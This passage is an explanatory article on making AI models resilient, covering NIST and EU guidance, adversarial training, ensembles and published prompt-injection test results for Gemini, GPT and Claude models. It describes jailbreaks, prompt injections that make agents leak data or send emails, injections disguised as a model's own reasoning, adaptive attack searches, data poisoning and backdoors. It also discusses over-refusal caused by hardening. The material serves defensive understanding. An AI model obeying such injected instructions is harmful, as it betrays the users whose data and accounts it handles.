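# How AI models are made resilient to failure and attack, and why recovering from a flaw in a model is hard

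## What does resilience mean for an AI model?

The resilience of an AI system is its ability to withstand a failure or an attack, keep working in some form, and return to normal. AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they need the same kinds of precautions as other important systems, such as the generators that hospitals keep and the copies of ledgers that banks store at a second site. Unlike most software, they also contain a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote line by line. Precautions that work against a dead disk or a power cut can leave a fault in that behaviour uncorrected.

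*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four ways to make AI models more resilient. An operator can harden the model so that attacks succeed less often, combine the outputs of several models into one decision (an ensemble), switch automatically from a failing or suspect model to another (failover), or keep backups. Which of these helps depends on what has gone wrong, and what can go wrong depends on what a model consists of.

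### Models, versions and systems

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input (a question, a photograph, a log of network traffic) into an output. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets their values. It starts with more or less random values, measures the error in the model's outputs on the training data, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times.

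Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a vast general collection of data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text. This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its abilities. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions and refusals of dangerous ones. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A model version is a checkpoint that someone has released or deployed under its own label. Two versions may share the same pre-training and differ only in their fine-tuning.

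Users rarely interact with a model on its own. The operator builds a system around it, including a prompt that contains standing instructions. Filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Some are safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that can block or redirect a request. Tools let the model search the web or run code. The system can also retrieve data, such as a company's documents, and give it to the model with the user's question. The same weights can behave quite differently in two such systems, and an operator can often change a prompt or a filter rule in minutes, without any training.

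An operator who tries to recover a system by restoring last month's weights, but leaves this month's prompt in place, has not restored last month's system. For AI in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues suggest that organisations track versions of prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules along with the model's configuration. Some of the parts around the model are also harder to control than others. When a service fetches records from a database by exact query, the operator can specify tightly what it may share. Megas and colleagues note that this control is harder when an AI component retrieves records by meaning.

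### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is narrower than resilience. It is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual or hostile, whereas resilience is a property of the whole system.

A bank might use a model to spot fraudulent payments. The model is robust if it still catches fraud when thieves split a large transfer into small, ordinary-looking ones. The bank's system is resilient if, when the model stops working or starts to miss fraud, payments continue under simpler rules, staff notice the problem, and a sound model is soon back in service. Either quality can exist without the other. A very robust model that runs on a single server becomes unavailable if that server fails, while a system with a mediocre model can be resilient if the bank expects the model's mistakes and has a backup ready.

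Hardening aims to make a model more robust. Failover and backups leave the model unchanged but help the system recover when it fails. Ensembles may serve both purposes, since the combined decision may resist an attack that fools one member, and the group may keep working when one member is missing.

### Four kinds of failure

An outage is the simplest case. The hardware fails, the network drops, or the outside company that runs the model stops answering requests. The weights are undamaged but can't be reached, so another machine with the same weights can take over. But spare capacity for AI is expensive. Megas and colleagues observe that AI workloads can need several orders of magnitude more resources than other computing, and they consider dedicated infrastructure appropriate for critical applications that require high availability and quick responses.

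Corruption affects the operator's stored files. A disk error or an intruder can alter the weights file, or somebody can tamper with the documents the system retrieves. The operator can detect a changed file by comparing its digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier, and can replace the file with an intact copy.

In a bad update, the operator deliberately installs a new model version, prompt or filter rule, and the system gets worse, perhaps only for some users or in one language. Every file is the one the operator meant to install, so nothing is technically broken. The operator can fix the problem with a rollback, which replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. Megas and colleagues suggest that organisations using AI for defence decide in advance what will trigger the rollback of a component, so that they can roll it back quickly.

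A model can also have a flaw that it learned in training, so that its weights produce the wrong behaviour even when they are exactly as the developer saved them. Such a model flaw may go unnoticed for months until someone finds an input that exposes it. The file's fingerprint matches, the servers run normally, and every copy has the same flaw. If the flaw arose in pre-training, the previous version may have it too.

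In practice, these failures differ in where a good copy of the model can be found. After an outage, it is on another machine. After corruption, it is in the backup, and after a bad update, it is the previous version. When developers discover a flaw that the model learned, there may be no good copy, in which case they have to make one.

### How attackers cause failures

All four failures can happen by accident, and attackers can also cause them on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks on AI partly by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. The main division is between attacks on a model in use and attacks on its training.

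An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a model err or misbehave. A few stickers on a stop sign, for example, may cause a car's vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. A user who asks plainly for a dangerous recipe and is refused may get it by presenting the request as part of a story. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, often on behalf of somebody else. An assistant asked to summarise a web page may forward the user's email because an invisible line on the page tells it to.

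Attackers can also manipulate the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Spammers might open hundreds of accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate, so that a filter trained on users' reports learns to let them through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-recognition system might work correctly except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the building's manager. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering directly with the model's weights.

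Poisoned data can lead to three of the four failures, depending on when the operator discovers it and which versions were trained on it. If the operator discovers the poisoned records before training, the failure is corrupted data, and a clean copy fixes it. If the discovery comes after a fine-tuning run on those records, the failure is a bad update, and the operator can go back to the previous model. If the records were used to pre-train every version the operator holds, the failure is a learned flaw. Jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs usually exploit weaknesses already in the weights, so other attackers can still exploit them after the operator blocks one attacker's account.

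### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance that sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Cyber AI Profile applies the framework, entry by entry, to three uses: securing an organisation's own AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attackers who use AI. In the resilience entry, PR.IR-03, which falls under "protect", Megas and colleagues give backups, model hardening, ensemble methods and automated failover as examples. They add that each has limitations that should shape how an organisation implements it, but they don't describe those limitations in the entry. Adversarial training (training a model on attacks against itself), ensembles and failover do have limitations.

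Megas and colleagues write that organisations securing their own AI may find it difficult to create backup systems or replacements for lost data. When earlier models share a newly found weakness, for instance to hostile inputs, they warn that building and releasing a replacement without it may be "non-trivial". This is serious for an operator because rollback and failover both rely on having another version that doesn't share the problem.

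The best-known phrase in the entry, "automated failover to trusted model versions", appears only in the column on AI for cyber defence, where the stated purpose is to keep defensive operations going during an adverse event. A trusted version is one that the operator has tested and relies on when another is in doubt. Instant replacement is clearly useful when the model monitors a network for intruders, since an attacker who disables the model also disables detection. Megas and colleagues give the entry a proposed priority of 1 for defence and 2 for securing AI systems in general. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot can borrow the idea, but the draft doesn't specifically advise it to.

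The draft is more concrete about backups. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to keep protected and regularly tested copies of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files, so that they can recover quickly from data poisoning or a compromised model. The clean datasets are important because they let a developer at least begin to train a new model, whereas a copy of the weights lets an operator restore an old one.

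The tables on recovery describe responses that take increasing effort. In the simplest cases, according to Megas and colleagues, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates software or changes credentials. In harder cases, it may have to roll back to an older version of the software system, and in the most complicated, it may have to retrain the model completely. They give no times or costs for these steps. They also recommend regularly testing backups and previous models for degradation, and point out that the training data may have caused the incident, in which case the organisation may need to change or add to the data to close the vulnerability.

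Elsewhere in those tables the guidance is thin. For organisations securing their own AI systems, six of the eight recovery entries consist only of a note that standard cybersecurity practices apply. One of the six is about checking a restored system before declaring it normal. In the column on cyber defence, the same entry recommends verifying that no poisoning remains in the restored model or data, and confirming accuracy and the rate of false alarms. A hospital's diagnostic model seems to need those checks just as much.

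NIST may yet fill such gaps. It published the draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. At its April workshop, staff raised for discussion the meaning of "standard cybersecurity practices apply" and the priority levels, which one option would abolish, according to the slides of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the project page still had the status "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. The page's new name, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, reflects the Trump administration's practice of referring to AI as "super intelligence". The December 2025 text therefore remains the latest version. It is advice from specialists, and no test results support the four mechanisms.

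NIST appears to doubt whether standard practice is enough. In November 2026, it published the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 participants (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the conclusion that incident response built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction, because a system can do harm through wrong outputs even if no one has broken into it.

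### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires resilience in AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, as it stood in April 2026, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's use of "robustness" thus covers spare equipment and contingency plans as well as the model's behaviour.

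*Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it is operating outside set boundaries. Failover, by contrast, is meant to keep the service running. Stopping is better for a machine that can injure someone, provided that a standstill is itself safe, but it would be close to useless for an intrusion detector.

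Article 15 also requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. The European Commission text does not prescribe hardening, ensembles or any other particular technique, and the measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks. Unlike NIST's list, these are obligations, but they do not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

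Neither NIST's draft nor the Act matches remedies to failures. On the definitions above, the four mechanisms divide the work as follows.

| Mechanism | Outage | Corruption of stored weights or data | Bad update | Flaw learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | No help | No help | No help, unless the update omitted earlier hardening | Main purpose: makes the model resist attacks that exploit the flaw |
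| Ensemble | Helps if the remaining models can decide without the missing one | Helps if the corruption affects a minority of the models | Helps if the operator updates the models at different times | Helps if the other models do not share the flaw |
| Failover | Main purpose: another model takes over at once | Helps if the fallback model has its own intact copy of weights and data | Helps if the fallback model does not have the update | Helps only if the fallback model lacks the flaw |
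| Backup | Restores lost files, but does not keep the service running meanwhile | Main purpose: supplies an intact copy | Makes rollback possible | Helps only if a stored version predates the flaw, or if clean data allow retraining |

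## How does adversarial training harden a model, and how well does it hold?

The main way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights to make the attacks fail. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where they could define exactly what an attacker was allowed to do. AI companies now use versions of it on language models that read email and browse the web for users, although nobody can define an attacker's options as exactly in that setting.

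### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's average error, called the loss, small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter goal. The loss should stay small even after an attacker has altered every example in the worst way the rules permit. In symbols, the developer solves

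min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and +ε.

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input such as an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over examples. The attacker's change to the input is δ, which has one entry for each pixel value, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any entry. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for the weights that keep that maximum loss small.

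If the loss on an image is small for every change within ε, no attack limited to those changes can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of changes, such as rotating the image.

For a real network, nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves an attack in small moves. One of their test cases was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, with ε set at 8 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. For a picture of a cat, one training step runs as follows:

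1. The program adds random noise to the picture, changing no colour value by more than 8.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows for each colour value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where a value has ended up more than 8 away from the original, the program sets it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
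5. It repeats the last three operations until it has made seven moves.
6. It feeds the altered picture to the network with the label "cat" and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Each move follows the rule x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient, α is the size of the move, and Π is the projection.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes less computation than PGD, makes one large move instead of several smaller ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on one-move attacks with a large ε, the networks overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. The researchers could not prove that PGD finds the worst case, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, it reached nearly the same loss every time. This makes a much stronger gradient-based attack unlikely, though still possible.

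### A worked example

A simple model shows why tiny changes can do damage and how adversarial training counters them. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. For one picture, the total is 0.5.

An attacker now shifts every input by 0.06, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by 0.006, so all 100 together lower it by 0.6. The total becomes −0.1, and the model outputs "not a cat". In general, the most an attacker can lower the total is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which here is 0.06 × 10. A model with more inputs, each with a weight of the same size, is therefore easier to fool with changes too small to see.

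To see the effect of training, suppose the evidence in the picture is uneven. Ten inputs point strongly towards "cat", each with a value of 0.32 in the direction of its weight, and the other 90 point weakly, with 0.02 each. The total is still 0.1 × (10 × 0.32 + 90 × 0.02) = 0.5. The attack lowers each strong input to 0.26, which still points towards "cat", but it lowers each weak input from 0.02 to −0.04, which counts against the right answer.

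To reduce the loss on this attacked picture, the training program raises the weights of the ten strong inputs and shrinks the other 90 towards zero. If the weak weights reach zero, the total for the original picture is 0.32 even if the strong ones stay at 0.1. The attacker can then remove only 10 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.06, which leaves 0.26, and the model still labels the picture "cat".

Adversarial training makes the model discard the real evidence in the 90 weak inputs, which supplied 0.18 of the original 0.5. In a blurred picture where the strong inputs are unclear, that evidence might have given the right answer. A large enough shift also still defeats the protection, since a shift of 0.4 per input would subtract 0.4 from the remaining total of 0.32 and flip the decision again.

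### What hardening achieved on images

Adversarial training has the same benefit and drawback in real networks. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack that stayed within the limit used in training, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

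Handwritten digits were easier to defend. The hardened network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. A normally trained network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits but only 6.4% under a weaker, one-step attack. But the hardened network's accuracy dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than the ε used in training.

Adversarial training also takes much more computing power. Each of the seven moves needs its own pass through the network and back, as does the final adjustment of the weights, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network has to be larger as well. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture.

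### What changes with language models

PGD doesn't work directly on text because it relies on small changes to the input, and text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change the word "cat" by a similarly small amount. Text also has no natural ε, since an attacker may add a whole page to a document.

Researchers have adapted gradient methods to text by using the gradient to suggest which tokens (words or pieces of words) to swap. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that one well-known method of this kind takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of 20 tokens. They think such attacks remain unreliable. With so many queries per attack, a developer could hardly generate a new one for every training example.

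One way around the problem is to alter the numbers a model computes from text, rather than the text itself. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers turn these into further lists, called activations. Both can change by small amounts, so methods like PGD work on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such methods. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) alter the embeddings and train the model to resist these changes while remaining useful on ordinary requests. They found that the resistance can carry over to attacks in real text. Casper and colleagues (2024) alter the activations instead, hoping to protect against failures the developer has no examples of, including backdoors. Some of the altered embeddings or activations probably correspond to no text that anyone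 could type, so some of the training may defend against attacks that can't happen.

Another way is to have a second language model write the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this at very large scale. GPT-Red is an automated red-teamer, a system that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. At the same time, OpenAI was training the models that GPT-Red attacked.

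In each round, the program picks a task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker may alter only one thing, for instance a single search result or a few unimportant files. It writes a prompt injection, tries it on the defender, examines the response, and revises the injection before submitting it. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker receives a reward if the injection works, and the defender receives one if it resists and completes the user's task. The program then updates the weights of both models.

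This is the same min-max objective, with a trained attacker in place of PGD. Because the attacker keeps changing, the defender can't succeed by memorising a list of attacks. According to Wallace and colleagues, the usual collections of attacks are so small that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. The defender is also rewarded for finishing the task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything, which would make it useless.

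### Google's results on Gemini

Developers of AI agents (models that take actions through tools such as email or a browser) have published how often prompt injection attacks succeeded before and after adding defenses. Google's report on Gemini is the most instructive because it includes the attacks that still work.

To build their training data, Shi and colleagues first wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses a tool and private information is present. Automated attackers then produced many thousands of injections that made the model leak the information. For each successful attack, the team generated a response in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They got these responses by adding a warning to the model's prompt and filtering the results. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and applied reinforcement learning. Google used the procedure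 in developing Gemini 2.5.

The team then ran fresh attacks on Gemini 2.5 and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. The attacker tried to make the model pass on the user's passport number through an email or a calendar event. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Two of the automated attacks, TAP and Actor-Critic, write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of odd tokens.

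| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. The hardening almost completely stopped attacks that used odd strings, even on the tool left out of training. It was much less effective against natural-language attacks, and the best attack on the calendar tool succeeded almost as often as before. The two models also differ in ways other than hardening. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made the natural-language attacks more effective, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

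Before these fresh attacks, the team had tested the models on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that if they had stopped there, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, helped most against the best calendar attack. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone cut TAP's success rate to 10.8%. On the hardened Gemini 2.5, the rate with the warning was 6.2%. But Shi and colleagues caution that the warning is probably well suited to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one tool call, and that some users want a model to share private data with people they trust.

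### OpenAI's results

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker writes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the injection. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack, in which an email in the user's inbox caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI shipped a newly trained model to all Atlas users, but gave no attack success rates for the agent before or after the training.

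One class of attack disguises injected text as the model's own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against the attacker GPT-Red. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, still worked on the newer model. The test used situations left out of training, but the attacker was the same one used in training.

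GPT-5.6 Sol barely improves on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in an outside test. The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt-injection benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. These figures come from Anthropic, a competitor. The benchmark also tests indirect injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads, whereas the 0.05% figure is for direct ones. Even so, the two results suggest that resistance to one very strong attacker doesn't fully carry over to others.

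### Anthropic's results

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, placing prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing to follow them. Its published attack success rates have fallen substantially, but they mostly measure the model together with its filters and other safeguards.

When Anthropic began testing a browser extension for its Claude models in August 2025, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate was about 1%, which Anthropic said "still represents meaningful risk". For Opus 4.8, Anthropic put it below 0.08% on internal tests that combine known techniques. For Opus 5, in July 2026, it was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based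 prompt injection*. The tests changed over this period, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also gives attack success rates for browser use without the safeguards, which come closer to measuring the model's own resistance. With extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Other changes in training may account for part of this large improvement. The 31.5% rate also implies that Opus 4.8's very low published rate owed much to safeguards outside the model.

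A more capable or more expensive model isn't always more robust. In the same browser test, the attack success rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the figures Schneier quotes are 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts. An operator who chose a model based on only one of these tests could pick the one that is weaker against the attacks it will face.

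Old tests also stop exposing a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, even without the added filters, on the evaluation first developed for Anthropic's 2025 browser pilot. The 3.70% comes from a newer test of the same model.

### Why fixed tests mislead

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the fullest study of this problem, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

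Their automated attacks all repeat the same steps. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works against the defended system, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better candidates. In another, a language model suggests variations on the most successful texts. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

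Three of the 12 defences relied on training. MetaSecAlign had allowed 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark, but it allowed 96% under the adaptive search. Attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded in every case tried. The other kinds of defence did little better. Attack success rates against two methods that add reminders or markers to the prompt rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Of four filters that screen for attacks, three let through over 90% of them, and the best let through 71%.

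The min-max objective explains why the two kinds of test disagree so much. A fixed test measures the loss at a few values of δ, usually ones that worked on an older model, while an attacker searches for the value that maximises the loss. A defence can lower the loss at every tested point and leave it high elsewhere, which is likely if the developers trained on similar examples. An adaptive attacker also learns from failed attempts, using a filter's confidence score or a partly successful reply to decide what to try next.

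Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses. In tests of eight defences on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues found that the adaptive version of an attack did worse than the ordinary one in 8 of 24 cases, perhaps because the defence gave the search a confusing signal without removing the weakness. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. A low success rate for any single attacker, human or machine, therefore sets only an upper limit on how good the defence can be.

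These results don't show that every kind of adversarial training fails. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures of the three trained defences to those of image models trained on fixed or weak attacks. They add that training has given meaningful robustness when the program optimises new attacks during training, as PGD does, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red's training is much closer to this second approach, but nobody has yet published a test of it as thorough and independent as the test of these 12 defences.

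### Accuracy and refusals

Hardening clearly made image models less accurate, but for language models, their developers say that such a loss is avoidable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge several studies in which adversarial fine-tuning made models slightly but noticeably less useful, and offer Gemini 2.5 as a counterexample. A hardened version of the model scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, level with other leading models. The score shows that a hardened model can perform well, but finding out how much the hardening reduced its performance would require a comparison with the same model trained without it.

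Over-refusal is harder to see in such scores. A model that has learned to distrust instructions inside documents may also ignore a legitimate one, such as a note in a shared file asking whoever edits it to update the date. OpenAI recognises that a model can look safer by refusing more or doing less. It says it tested GPT-5.6 for this and found normal abilities unaffected, but it gives no figures for refusals in its announcement, and no outside group appears to have measured them.

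Adversarial training also takes more computing power than it used to. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and they call it the largest documented safety training run. Few other organisations could afford that. An operator that fine-tunes an open model for its own use will mostly have to rely on the original developer's hardening.

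Adversarial training protects mainly against attacks that resemble those used in training. Shi and colleagues used the same attack methods to train Gemini and to test it, and they describe any protection against unknown methods as "unquantifiable". Wallace and colleagues made gains but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Developers mostly don't claim that their models are immune to attack. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams aimed at people. The case for hardening is that it makes attacks more difficult. An attacker who needs more attempts, skill or computing power may give up or be detected. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly successful attack on an unprotected Gemini 2.0, so there was plenty of room to increase the cost.

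Nasr and colleagues don't refute this, because they tested whether a defence could be broken at all rather than how difficult that would be. They deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day, but they grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The evidence is mixed on whether hardening makes models take more effort to attack. On Gray Swan's benchmark, as Schneier notes, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%), so Opus 5 takes more effort to attack. But TAP needed only 2,160 queries to build a calendar attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time on the hardened Gemini 2.5, half the 4,320 it needed to build its best one on Gemini 2.0.

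How much hardening helps also depends on how many times an attacker can try. A strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently, which favours hardening, but 63% is still a poor result for the defender. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long public contest in which participants made more than two million attempts and broke every agent in it.

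A service can limit attempts from one account or close the account. It has less control over an injection on a public web page, which thousands of agents may read without the attacker doing anything more. If a million agents read the page, an injection with a 0.08% success rate would still hijack 800 of them. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a bad summary, but not if the agents can send money. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites where the task doesn't require an account, and to check what it is about to do before they confirm a purchase or an email.

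## When does combining several models make a system safer?

An ensemble of models makes a system safer when its members fail on different inputs. If one fraud model misses a fraudulent payment and two others catch it, the bank avoids a loss without repairing the first model. The extra models don't help if they miss the same payment. Hardening leaves every model open to some attacks, so the safety an ensemble adds depends on how often the other models fail when the first one does.

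### Ways to combine models

In a majority vote, each model answers separately and the system takes the answer that most of them give. Voting suits decisions with a short list of possible answers, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". It is awkward for free text, because two good summaries of a document rarely use the same words.

Averaging works on numbers, such as each model's estimate of the chance that a payment is fraudulent. It uses more information than a vote, but one model's extreme output can change the result more. Suppose two sound models estimate 0.7 and 0.6, while an attacker has made the third output 0. The average is 0.43, so a bank that blocks payments that score above 0.5 would let this one through, whereas a vote would block it by two to one.

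Where stopping is safe, a system can also be designed to act only when its models agree, and otherwise stop or ask a person. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described two examples from conventional software. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

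Finally, one model can check another's work, as the safety classifiers around a chatbot do. A checker can be much smaller than the model it checks, so it needs less compute. But every extra checker adds false alarms. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each blocks 1% of harmless requests, the system may refuse up to 3% of them.

### How much independence is worth

Suppose three models each err on 10% of inputs, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. The majority is wrong if exactly two models err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

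3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors have one shared cause, such as the same mislabelled training examples. The shared cause makes all three models wrong on 5% of inputs. On the other 95%, each model errs independently about 5.26% of the time, which keeps its total error at 10%. The vote is wrong on 0.8% of those inputs, so its overall error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

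| Number of models | Vote's error if all errors are independent | Vote's error if half of each model's errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Adding models nearly eliminates the independent errors, but the vote's error rate never falls below 5%. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly separate components fail together because they share a cause. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar floor under more general assumptions about correlated errors. Voting also requires models that are usually right. If three independent models each err 60% of the time, their majority vote errs about 65% of the time.

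A common formula converts correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to a single model that attempts the same competition maths problem many times. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones. Prompting the attempts to use different reasoning strategies, which the study had expected to make the errors more varied, didn't solve the problem.

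Different models can be nearly as redundant. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors that different small language models made in rough numerical estimates. By the formula, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

### N-version programming

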